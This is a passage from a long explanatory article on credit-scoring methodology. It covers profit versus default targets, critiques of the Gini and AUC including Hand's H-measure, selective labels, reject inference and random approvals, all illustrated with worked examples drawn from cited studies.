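Transactors also look better by this comparison, because they return 2.57% with no default risk, while American banks earn about 1.5% on their assets overall. They are worth little mainly because their balances are small. At the average balances in the study by Adams and colleagues, these returns come to roughly $20 a year for a transactor and $300 for someone constantly in debt. Transactors have no default risk partly because Drechsler and colleagues reclassify any account that starts to borrow. A lender can't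 be sure when approving new customers that they will always pay in full.

Card lenders seem to value information about which customers carry a balance. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2023) reports that the share of American credit cards whose lenders told credit bureaus how much customers actually paid fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, while sharing didn't fall for other kinds of credit. The researchers attribute the drop to the bureaus' new use of these figures to identify customers who spend heavily or carry debt. Lenders evidently didn't want competitors to learn which customers were profitable.

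### Unused limits and repeat customers

Many cardholders use little of their available credit. According to the analytics firm KBRA Financial Intelligence, Americans used less than 20% of their total card limits throughout 2025. An unused limit earns no interest, but it can add to the loss on a default. Suppose a customer with a $10,000 limit usually owes $500. If she loses her job, borrows another $8,000 on the card and then stops paying, the lender loses up to $8,500. In the profit formula, R depends on her usual balance and L on her balance at default, but a default label doesn't include either amount.

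Repeat business can make a thin loan worthwhile. If a borrower who repays has a chance q of taking another loan worth V in profit, the break-even risk becomes

(R + qV) / (R + qV + L)

If A has a 50% chance of returning for a loan worth $200, A's expected profit rises from $27 to $125, and the break-even risk rises from 2.4% to 4%. But V is hard to estimate. Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto (2016), in *The use of profit scoring as an alternative to credit scoring systems*, note that a bank's customer may hold anything from a mortgage to a credit card and deal with the bank both online and in branches, which makes the customer's value hard to determine.

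### Evidence from peer-to-peer loans

Returns are easier to calculate in peer-to-peer lending, where individuals fund other people's loans through an online platform, because some platforms publish every payment. Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto used 40,901 loans that the American platform Lending Club issued between 2008 and June 2012, of which 11.74% failed. They measured returns by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the payments received are worth the amount lent. They illustrate it with three people who each borrow $100 at 10%. One repays $110, for a return of 10%. The other two count equally as defaults, but one repays $102, for a return of 2%, and the other repays $5, for a return of −95%.

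Lending Club graded its loans from A, the safest, to G, and set interest rates by grade:

| Grade | Loans | Default rate | Average interest rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13,222 | 6.28% | 7.42% | 3.79% |
| B | 13,742 | 11.54% | 11.33% | 4.33% |
| C | 8,169 | 15.56% | 13.94% | 3.63% |
| D | 4,436 | 18.46% | 16.15% | 3.91% |
| E | 1,046 | 20.65% | 17.78% | 3.03% |
| F | 224 | 25.00% | 19.27% | 2.15% |
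| G | 62 | 33.87% | 21.03% | −2.80% |

Defaults were almost three times as common in grade D as in grade A, but average returns were practically the same. The table is weaker evidence that some grades paid better than others. Individual returns varied so widely that only grade B's average differs clearly from the rest, judging by the study's test statistics. Grade G also contains just 62 loans.

The purpose of the loan made more difference. Loans listed under "credit card" defaulted slightly more often than car loans (9.29% against 8.84%) but returned 6.27% against 4.54%. Most of the gap in returns came from interest rates, which were 1.6 percentage points higher on the card loans. Small-business loans were bad by both measures. They defaulted most often, at 20.44%, and lost 3.10% a year because their average interest rate of 11.85% was far too low for the risk.

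Wang and Ni used a much larger sample from the same platform, 1,123,895 loans issued before August 2016. Lending Club had charged off 219,809 of them, as it does once a loan is more than 150 days late. Investors still got back more than they had lent on 18,950 of these defaulted loans, or 8.6%. Some defaulted loans had a higher annualised return than some loans that were repaid in full, which can happen when a borrower at a high interest rate stops paying near the end.

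These figures also show that default is closely tied to loss, since the other 91% of defaulted loans lost money and every fully repaid loan made some. A bank would still lose money on a loan that returned slightly more than the amount lent, because it also has to pay for its own funding. Wang and Ni also dropped loans that were still in repayment. Some Lending Club loans ran for five years, so their sample contains too many that ended early, through default or early repayment. The count of 18,950 is reliable, but the percentages may not hold for all of the platform's loans. The two studies are also not independent, because their periods overlap.

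A measure of profit can be a poor proxy too. Westland, Phan and Tan (2018), in *Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks*, argue that finding profitable borrowers is more useful than separating good borrowers from bad. But they had no data on recoveries or the length of the 784 loans they studied, so they counted a repaid loan as principal times interest and a default as zero. This amounts to setting L, the loss from a default, to zero, which raises the break-even risk to 100% and makes every loan appear worth making.

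### When default is a good enough stand-in

A lender that offers everyone the same deal can fairly reply that it doesn't need a separate measure of profit. The profit formula can be rearranged as

R − p(R + L)

If R and L are the same for everyone, profit falls linearly as p rises, so ranking applicants by default risk also ranks them by profit. *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (Palaisti, 2026) makes the same point about dividing a lending budget among 16 American industries. If the margin, the costs and the share lost on default are the same across industries, the allocation with the lowest expected loss also has the highest net return.

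The reply works for A and B if both bring in $150. B's loan then loses $219 on average, so the lender is right to decline it. But the ranking reverses once B's revenue exceeds about $412, and in the example it is $900. Palaisti also tried a version in which each industry paid its own estimated credit spread, which materially changed which industries were close to the cut-off.

A lender that makes small loans with the same size, price and term comes close to meeting the condition. Recoveries, early repayment and repeat business must also be similar at every level of risk, or at least not differ enough to change how borrowers rank. Credit cards can't meet the condition even if every customer has the same interest rate and limit, because one customer may carry $4,000 of debt all year while another pays in full each month.

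Lenders that charge different prices can keep their default model and give each loan its own cut-off, R/(R + L). Instead of a 5% limit for everyone, A would need a default risk below 2.4% and B a risk below 13%. This corrects for differences the lender knows in advance, such as the interest rate and the size of the loan. To account for early repayment or card use, the lender would also have to predict the customer's behaviour.

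## Can a scorecard with a better Gini serve the lender worse?

It can, even if the lender only wants to avoid defaults. A lender usually fits its model by minimising log loss, then compares finished scorecards by their Ginis. But its losses depend on which applicants clear the cut-off, and neither log loss nor the Gini measures that directly. Still, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, call the Gini the most widely used measure of scorecards in retail banking in the UK and the EU.

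### Training, grading and lending

Finlay uses two models and two applicants to illustrate the gap between training a model and lending with it. Both applicants turn out to be good payers. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance of being a good payer is above 0.8.

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Likelihood | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.735 | Applicant 2 only |
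| Model 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.697 | both |

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened, which here is the product of the two estimates. Logistic regression chooses the weights that maximise it, which is equivalent to minimising the log loss. Model 1 has the higher likelihood because its 0.98 for Applicant 2 more than makes up for its 0.75 for Applicant 1. But the lender gains nothing from extra certainty about Applicant 2, whom it would accept anyway, and with Model 1 it turns away Applicant 1, a good customer.

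The Gini doesn't reward extra certainty, but it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, even if both applicants are far from the cut-off. Suppose a lender tests its old scorecard and a new one on ten people, of whom seven repaid (G) and three defaulted (B):

| Scorecard | Highest score to lowest | Gini | Defaults among top 8 | Defaults among top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | G G G B G G G G B B | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
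| New | G G G G G G B B G B | 0.81 | 2 | 0 |

The new scorecard has a much better Gini, but a lender that approves eight of the ten applicants would get twice as many defaults with it. A lender that approves only five should switch to it. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) expects such reversals to be common, because analysts often compare similar models that they have improved in small steps. He cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a single model that was best at every cut-off.

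### Optimising the Gini directly

Finlay used his Experian data to test whether these gaps matter on real applications. He built scorecards with a genetic algorithm, a search that starts with many candidate scorecards, combines the weights of the better ones, changes a few weights at random and repeats. It can maximise any measure calculated from the scores, including the Gini. Finlay worked with 1,500 scorecards at a time for up to 1,000 rounds. Some searches started from random weights and others from 100 scorecards he had fitted by logistic regression.

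He ran separate searches for the highest Gini and for the lowest share of bad payers approved when the lender rejects 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of applicants. He then compared the results with linear regression, logistic regression and a neural network on the one-fifth of accounts he had set aside.

| Measure | Best genetic-algorithm result | Best conventional result |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.7255 | 0.7248 |
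| Bad payers approved, rejecting 5% | 72.11% | 72.23% |
| Bad payers approved, rejecting 10% | 56.03% | 55.73% |
| Bad payers approved, rejecting 25% | 28.22% | 27.70% |
| Bad payers approved, rejecting 50% | 8.40% | 8.55% |

Optimising the lender's measure directly helped slightly in three cases and hurt slightly in two. The accounts set aside would have included about 2,650 bad payers, so even the largest gap, at the 25% reject rate, comes to about 14 people.

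In the same experiment, one model had a better Gini than another but a slightly worse outcome. At the 25% reject rate, one logistic regression with a Gini of 0.7223 approved 28.41% of the bad payers. A linear regression with the lowest Gini of any model, 0.7189, approved 27.70%. The difference is about 19 bad payers, which could easily be chance.

Finlay also found that a search could optimize the measure for too long. Performance on the accounts used for fitting kept improving even after performance on other accounts had peaked and begun to fall, because the search was by then fitting quirks of one sample. He limited this overfitting by ending a search after 50 rounds without improvement on a separate validation sample.

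The published version of this work, *Are we modelling the right thing?* (Finlay, 2009), concludes that modelling and business objectives are well aligned. Finlay's results support this for the objectives he tested, but all of these were measured by counting good and bad payers. A lender that trains a scorecard on log loss and evaluates it by Gini probably loses little from the mismatch. It may still lose a lot if default is a poor stand-in for profit, but this experiment could not detect that loss.

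### Hand's objection to the Gini

Hand's more fundamental complaint concerns the relative cost of declining a good payer and approving a bad one, which determines the break-even risk. A lender that doesn't yet know its break-even risk, perhaps because it expects interest rates to change, can test a scorecard at many possible values and average the results.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that several familiar measures are averages of this kind. For a break-even risk c, they define the cost of a model's mistakes, which they call regret, as

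R(c) = c × (share of applicants who are good but declined) + (1 − c) × (share who are bad but approved)

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, gives equal weight to every break-even risk c from 0 to 1. The log loss uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so it weights regret at a break-even risk of 1% about 25 times as heavily as at 50%. The weights in the AUC, and therefore in the Gini, come from the model's own predictions. If a well-calibrated model puts most applicants' risk between 8% and 12%, its AUC mainly reflects its mistakes at break-even risks in that range. If its predictions are spread from 1% to 40%, its AUC reflects mistakes across that whole range.

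Hand calls it incoherent that the AUC weights the costs of mistakes differently for different models. The cost of a bad loan depends on the lender's margins and losses, and it doesn't change when the lender tries a different model. He likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller. In one of his artificial examples, two models both have an AUC of 0.75. For one of them, the AUC puts about 70% of the weight on the case where both kinds of mistake cost the same, and for the other it puts none there.

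His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model:

H = 1 − L/L_max

Here L is the model's regret averaged over c with fixed weights, and L_max is the same average for a model that can't tell good payers from bad. H runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. Hand recommends that researchers choose weights to suit the problem, but he also proposes a default, 6c(1 − c), which is highest when c is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

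Hand tried both measures on a small set of bank customers. A model based on age, children, other dependants and having a phone had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A model based on the value of the customer's home, the mortgage balance and regular outgoings had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. So AUC and H can rank models differently on real data. But both models were weak, with Ginis of 0.13 and 0.18, and Hand gives no margin of error for the 0.003 gap in H. The example doesn't show that lenders often choose the wrong scorecard.

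### Replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from an assumption Hand made, that users always set the best cut-off for their costs. They consider this too optimistic. If the user instead picks an applicant at random and takes that person's score as the cut-off, and all values of c are equally likely, the expected loss is

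2π₀π₁(1 − AUC) + (π₀² + π₁²)/2

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of good and bad payers. These shares are the same for every model, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. Flach and colleagues also pointed out that H is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones.

Their mathematics is sound, but no lender picks its cut-off by drawing an applicant at random. Hand and Anagnostopoulos themselves offer a more realistic defence of the Gini. They accept that the AUC is coherent when the user has to select a fixed share of cases, as a fraud team does when it has time to investigate only so many transactions. A lender with a target approval rate is in a similar position. But the AUC treats every approval rate as equally likely, so even if a lender always approves 70–80% of applicants, the measure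 gives just as much weight to approving 5–15%. If the lender already knows the share, Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend counting the mistakes at that share instead.

Hand's default weights don't suit most lenders either. They put only about 10% of the weight on break-even risks below 20%, the range that includes both loans in the earlier profit example. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced the default with one that depends on the sizes of the two classes. Flores and colleagues address the problem more directly by averaging regret only over a plausible range of break-even risks, such as 5–20%. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) likewise recommend comparing models by their expected loss under the method the user will follow to set the cut-off.

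The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) warn that any measure averaged over cut-offs, including H, may rank models differently from how they would rank at the cut-off in use.

### The Gini a business plan needs

In *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) still use the Gini, but they work backwards from the lender's plan to find the lowest Gini that would make the plan achievable. Both work at the consumer lender Mcredit in Hanoi. In their main example, 10% of all applicants are bad payers, and the lender wants to approve 75% of applicants and have at most 4% of the approved loans go bad.

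Of every 100 applicants, 90 are good and 10 are bad. The lender approves 75, of whom at most 3 can be bad (4% of 75), so at least 72 must be good. The scorecard therefore has to place at least 80% of the good payers (72 of 90) above the cut-off, but at most 30% of the bad ones (3 of 10).

To turn these percentages into a Gini, Tran and Nguyen assume that the scores of good and bad payers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart. If A is the approval rate, b the highest acceptable bad rate among approved loans and p the bad rate among all applicants, the plan requires

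d′ = Φ⁻¹(A(1 − b)/(1 − p)) − Φ⁻¹(Ab/p)

Gini = 2Φ(d′/√2) − 1

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For this plan:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366

Gini = 2Φ(0.966) − 1 = 0.666

Their other plan sets a profit target of 700 per applicant, in arbitrary units, when a good loan earns 1,500 and a bad one loses 9,000. Approving everybody would earn only 450 per applicant, so to reach the target the lender must tell good payers from bad with a Gini of 0.536.

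Tran and Nguyen then built a scorecard on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications, and tested it on 300 of them. Its Gini was 0.602, below the 0.666 required for the approval plan but above the 0.536 required for the profit plan. The profit plan requires a lower Gini because it lets the lender choose its cut-off. On their assumptions, a scorecard that only just meets the profit target would approve about 78% of applicants, and 5.8% of those loans would go bad, which breaks the approval plan's 4% limit. A lender using the scorecard with a Gini of 0.602 could stay within that limit by lowering its approval target from 75% to about 67%.

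The test sample included only 90 bad payers, so the 95% confidence interval for the Gini is wide, from 0.483 to 0.721. Tran and Nguyen estimate a 15% chance that the scorecard really meets the requirement for the approval plan and an 86% chance that it meets the one for the profit plan. The 86% looks too high, because when they split the data at random 50 times, the Gini averaged 0.555, barely above the profit requirement.

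That requirement also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the scores. Across nine variants, the approval plan needed a Gini of 0.650 to 0.675, while the profit plan needed 0.415 to 0.560. This weakens their result for a larger dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, where the scorecard reached 0.471. They give that scorecard less than a 0.1% chance of meeting either plan, but it would meet the profit plan under two of their own variants.

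### One Gini, many default rates

The same assumptions show why a Gini on its own doesn't imply any particular default rate. With a Gini of 0.602, the share of approved loans that go bad would be:

| Bad rate among all applicants | Approving 50% | Approving 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 11.0% |

The Gini measures how well a scorecard separates good payers from bad ones, and it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If a lender moves into a riskier market, its default rate can more than double while its Gini stays the same. The Gini it needs to meet the approval plan rises with the share of bad applicants. Tran and Nguyen find that if 4% of applicants are bad, the lender can meet the plan by approving people at random, but if 20% are bad, it needs a Gini of 0.899, which few scorecards reach.

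A lender therefore needs a good estimate of the bad rate among all its applicants to judge whether a Gini is high enough, but its records give that rate only for the applicants it approved.

### How much the choice of metric matters

Choosing the wrong metric often makes little difference, because scorecards built from the same data tend to perform almost alike. Finlay's results are an example of the flat maximum effect, in which many quite different sets of weights predict nearly as well as the best set. Gayler gives two reasons to expect this in credit scoring. Default depends so much on events after the application that no model separates good and bad payers cleanly, which makes differences between methods hard to see. Skilled analysts also compensate for the weaknesses of whatever method they use, for instance by adding combinations of variables that a plain regression would miss.

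Gayler sees the flat maximum as an advantage because it lets lenders choose a scorecard for other reasons, such as how well it will hold up over time. He discusses a decision tree that fits past loans better than a simple linear model but deteriorates faster as the applicants change, and may end up worse. He gives no figures, but lenders keep scorecards for years, so faster deterioration may be a more common reason than the weighting problem Hand identified for a scorecard with a better Gini to serve a lender worse.

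The machine-learning model in *Credit Scores* beat the conventional American score by about 0.1 in the Gini, although both predicted the same outcome, a payment 90 or more days late within two years. The study estimates that the conventional score puts 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. Of those it labels subprime, 22% default at the rate of the next safer category and 15% at the rate of the next riskier one. These errors would matter to any lender, because the default rate is 44% for subprime, 22% for the safer category and 68% for the riskier one. The gap can't be attributed to the method alone, because the researchers couldn't see how the conventional score works, and its makers may have given up some accuracy to keep it easy to explain.

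Small gaps in the Gini can also arise by chance. Suppose a lender tests ten equally good scorecards, each on its own sample, and their Ginis vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, as Ginis did across Tran and Nguyen's random splits. The highest of the ten will overstate that scorecard's true Gini by about 0.077 on average. This overstatement is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it grows with the number of scorecards the lender tests.

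On Tran and Nguyen's assumptions, raising the Gini from 0.602 to 0.666 would let a lender approve 75% of applicants instead of 67% at the same 4% bad rate. A gain of 0.0007, like the one Finlay got by optimising the Gini directly, would raise the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When two scorecards' Ginis are that close, a lender would do better to count the defaults that each scorecard lets through near its own cut-off, and to repeat the count on more recent loans.

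## What can the model not learn from the loans the lender approved?

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so its training data contain no labels for the applicants it declined. Researchers call this selective labels. The next scorecard must still rate everyone who applies, including people like those the lender used to decline.

### A good test on the wrong people

Suppose a lender tests a new scorecard on eight past applicants. Its loan officers had declined two of them, Gus and Ivo, because both were vague on the phone about their other debts, which the application data don't include.

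| Applicant | New score | Old decision | Outcome if given a loan | Label in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 700 | approved | repays | repaid |
| Gus | 680 | declined | defaults | none |
| Hana | 670 | approved | repays | repaid |
| Ivo | 650 | declined | defaults | none |
| Jun | 630 | approved | repays | repaid |
| Kim | 610 | approved | defaults | defaulted |
| Lea | 590 | declined | repays | none |
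| Max | 560 | approved | defaults | defaulted |

Among the five approved applicants, the scorecard ranks every good payer above both defaulters, so its Gini is 1. Across all eight applicants, it ranks only ten of the 16 pairs correctly, so its Gini is 0.25. In the lender's records, two loans pass a cut-off of 640, and neither defaulted. If the lender now drops the phone calls and relies on the scorecard with that cut-off, it will approve Fay, Gus, Hana and Ivo, and two of them will default.

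Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured this gap with data that few researchers have. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally reject. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo usually accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if the random sample was representative, roughly 73–84% of the people it declined would have gone bad.

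When the researchers tested a scorecard only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12, or about 0.25 on the Gini scale. They also simulated a lender that retrained its scorecard over 500 rounds of applications. Tests on accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of its approved loans would go bad, but on a representative sample the figure was 21%. Such tests can also understate the Gini, because a lender that has already turned away the obviously bad applicants is left with people who are harder to tell apart. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), earlier studies found that tests on accepted applicants also misstate how fair a lending model is to applicants as a whole.

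More data from approved loans may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example with a single yes-or-no characteristic. The lender approves only people who have it, and all of them repay. No loan in the new data is evidence against a larger weight on that characteristic, so retraining raises the weight to the highest value the lender allows.

Selective labels also make it harder to notice three of the Goodhart variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, and none of these three requires anyone to cheat.

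### Why the safest-looking applicants are riskier than they look

A lender that approves people for their low estimated risk will approve some whose risk it has underestimated. This is the regressional variant. Suppose the estimate r̂ equals the true risk r plus an independent error. Across applicants, the true risk has mean μ and variance τ², the error has mean zero and variance σ², and both are roughly normal. The average true risk of people with a given estimate is then

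E[r | r̂] = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (r̂ − μ)

If the average risk is 10%, τ is 4 percentage points and σ is 2, the fraction is 16/20, or 0.8. Applicants with an estimate of 4% will default at a rate of 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2%. A lender with a break-even risk of 5% would lose money on them.

A calibrated score avoids this. Calibration means that 4% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 4% default, so the people in this example would have received a prediction of 5.2%. The score is still wrong about individuals, but its errors cancel out among people with the same prediction, and therefore among everyone who clears the cut-off. Minimising the log loss encourages calibration, because the prediction that minimises it for a group is the group's actual default rate. But this applies only to the people in the training data, so a score calibrated on approved borrowers may be badly wrong for everyone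 else.

Competition between lenders can bring the problem back even if every lender's score is calibrated on all applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk, and each lender's own checks identify the right group 80% of the time. An applicant who looks safe to a given lender then has a 7% risk (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%). Lenders charge safe-looking applicants less, and applicants take the cheapest offer, choosing at random if several are equally cheap. With two lenders, 7.7% of the people who borrow at the low price default. With five, 9.0% do.

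The default rate rises because an applicant with a 5% chance of default gets a low price from most lenders and could end up with any of them. An applicant with a 15% chance usually gets a low price only from a lender that has underestimated the risk, and accepts that lender's offer. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is weaker if lenders buy the same bureau data and so make the same mistakes. A lender can correct for it by recalibrating its score on its own past loans, because those loans already reflect which customers it wins from competitors. The correction works until a new competitor enters the market or an existing one improves its model.

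### Applicants unlike any in the data

A lender that lowers its cut-off may reach people for whom it has no repayment outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to Lending Club in 2012. Lending Club funded none of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 and none of the 23,097 without a score. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports a similar floor in 2014, when the lowest funded score was 662 and 66% of declined applications fell below it.

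Suppose 8% of a lender's borrowers default at a credit score of 720 and 16% at 670, and the lender has no loans below 670. The prediction for someone with a score of 620 then depends mostly on the type of model. Logistic regression continues the trend and predicts about 29%. A model built from decision trees, which sort applicants into ranges, puts 620 in the same range as the lowest scores in its data and predicts about 16%. The true figure could be 45% if many people with such scores have recently been bankrupt. In this extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the relationship between score and default may have been sound where the lender observed it.

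Some lenders seek out such applicants. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a new model at Affirm, an American company that finances purchases at checkout. Affirm uses it to approve people whom its earlier models would have declined, including some with no FICO score, the standard American credit score. Affirm may have other data on these people, but it can only find out how they repay its loans by lending to them.

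### When the terms change the risk

A label records how someone repaid a loan on particular terms. A higher interest rate makes each instalment harder to pay, and a higher credit limit lets a borrower build up more debt. If a lender changes the terms because of a prediction based on the old ones, it may alter the default risk it was trying to predict, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

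Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $5,000 at 15%, due in a single payment, and 6% of borrowers default and repay nothing. Its expected profit is $405 per loan. If the lender raises the interest rate to 25% and the default rate stays the same, profit rises to $875. But if the higher interest rate raises the default rate to 14%, profit is $375, less than the $405 it made at 15%.

Past records can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. A lender that gave its highest limits to its safest customers will see fewer defaults among customers with high limits. A model that uses the limit as an input may then predict that a risky customer will become safer if the lender raises her limit.

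In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) used an experiment to separate the effect of loan terms on repayment from the effect of who borrows. A South African lender mailed about 58,000 former customers offers with randomly chosen interest rates. Some of those who accepted then learned they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. People who had agreed to the same offer ended up with different rates, so any difference in repayment came from the rate, not from who had applied. The lender also promised a random group good rates on future loans if they repaid on time.

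Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that borrowers' incentives affected repayment, and roughly estimated that these incentives caused 13–21% of defaults. The lender specialised in high-risk borrowers and wrote only to former customers, so the figure may be quite different for an ordinary bank. But the design would work for other lenders. They could randomise rates or limits within a narrow range before relying on repayment records from old loans to set new terms.

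### Estimating how declined applicants would have repaid

Reject inference tries to fill in the missing labels. In a common version called parcelling, the lender

1. trains a model on approved loans;
2. scores the declined applicants and sorts them into bands;
3. assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than that of approved borrowers in the same band;
4. gives declined applicants good and bad labels at random, at the assumed rates;
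5. trains a new model on everyone.

If 8% of the approved borrowers in a band defaulted, the lender might assume that declined applicants in that band are 1.5 times as risky. It would then label 24 out of 200 declined applicants as bad. The lender can't tell from the records of approved loans whether the right multiplier was 1.5, 1 or 3.

The right number is 1 if the lender based its past decisions only on data that the model also has. Approved and declined applicants with the same data would then be equally likely to repay, and a logistic regression of the right form wouldn't need correcting. Loan officers' phone calls break this condition, as they did for Gus and Ivo. The lender usually can't tell from its data whether the condition holds.

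Statisticians can estimate the difference if they find a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts default but had no influence of its own on the decision. Bücker proves that a scorecard optimised to predict default leaves no such variable among the characteristics it can use. The scorecard uses any characteristic that improves the prediction, so that characteristic affects who gets a loan. The better a lender uses its data to select borrowers, the harder it is to correct for that selection afterwards. An exception is a characteristic that matters in a way the scorecard can't represent, such as age in a linear scorecard when both the youngest and the oldest applicants are risky.

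Bücker also reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. In an earlier study of the same data, he and two colleagues had used months at the current address as their shadow variable. It had little effect on acceptance but was also a weak predictor of default. By his new estimate, a good payer's odds of acceptance could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of a bad payer with the same recorded data. He doesn't vouch for the exact limits, but the range is far too wide for the bank to use in labelling the people it declined.

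Researchers disagree about whether reject inference helps in practice. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some put any benefit down to pure chance, while others expect moderate improvements. Most studies can't settle this because they test their methods on accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues could use Monedo's random sample instead:

| Treatment of declined applicants in training | AUC | Bad rate among approved loans |
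|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a fixed score threshold | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected applicants (the researchers' own method) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The bad rates are averages over approval rates of 20% to 40%. Labelling everyone bad did serious damage, and the other established methods made little difference.

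Reweighting can also leave a lender with very little information. In the German bank's data, one accepted applicant would have had to represent 307 applicants, and the 4,000 accepted loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

Kozodoi and colleagues' method first removes declined applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, whose labels would be little more than guesses, and those who are very similar, who add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels the clearest remaining cases, more of them as bad than as good. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also warn against extrapolating blindly from accepted to declined applicants, and use outlier detection to choose whom to label. *Balancing Performance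 and Inclusion*, another paper on their method, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

Kozodoi and colleagues value the gain from their training method at $2.97 on a $375 loan if the lender loses half of what it is owed on a default. They found a larger gain from correcting how the model is tested. They add declined applicants to the test data and randomly label each one good or bad, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard. They repeat the draw many times and average the resulting AUC or bad rate. This reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and the error in the bad rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

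Using these tests to choose the approval rate raised the lender's calculated return by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent. The researchers also report a gain of $29.27 per loan, but the two figures are inconsistent, since 5.67% of $375 is only about $21. The method also relies on old scores for the declined applicants. In the simulations, it still worked better than ignoring those applicants when their scores were poor. But Monedo approved loans automatically, so hidden reasons for past decisions probably mattered less there than at a bank whose staff often overrule the scorecard.

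Some lenders can look up how declined applicants repaid credit elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American mortgages, uses late payments on any other kind of credit in the 24 months after the application. Those payment records are available for nearly all the declined applicants. The outcomes are real, but they come from different loans, and *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, a practitioner's guide, warns that a different lender, limit or set of terms can lead to very different repayment. A person may keep paying a $200 card bill in months when they couldn't afford a $2,000 mortgage payment.

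### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can avoid these assumptions by lending to some applicants below its cut-off, chosen at random so that loan officers don't pick the most promising cases. It should also record each applicant's chance of selection, so that it knows how many declined applicants each loan represents.

Suppose 10,000 people apply. The lender approves 6,000 by score, of whom 300 (5%) default. It also approves 80 (2%) of the remaining 4,000 at random, and 24 of those 80 (30%) default. The lender can therefore estimate that about 1,200 of the 4,000 would have defaulted, making the default rate among all applicants 15%. Because the random sample has only 80 loans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 19%. But Tran and Nguyen call this rate the most influential input to the Gini a lender needs, so even a rough estimate is better than using the 5% rate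 from the loans approved by score.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this approach on three real datasets with two machine-learning methods. Approving a random 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how badly selection was distorting the model, at almost no cost. Accuracy, as usually measured, was highest when nobody was approved at random, even though random approvals improved the quality of the lender's rejections. A lender that judges the experiment by accuracy might therefore cancel it while it is working.

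The cost isn't always negligible. If each good loan earns $900 and each bad one loses $6,000, the 80 loans lose about $94,000. Under the loan terms Kozodoi and colleagues assume, Monedo's 1,967 random approvals would have lost about $158,000, or $80 each. A lender can save money by sampling only just below the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about applicants further down. It can also offer smaller loans, but this brings back the causal problem, because people may repay $1,000 more reliably than $10,000.

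### Bandit methods

A random sample costs the same even after the lender has learned what it needs to know. Bandit methods adjust how much the lender experiments as results come in. *Profitable Bandits* (Achab, Clémençon and Garivier, 2018) applies them to a lender that sorts applicants into categories and decides in each round which categories to lend to. If borrowers either repay with 10% interest or repay nothing, a category is profitable when more than 90.9% of its borrowers repay.

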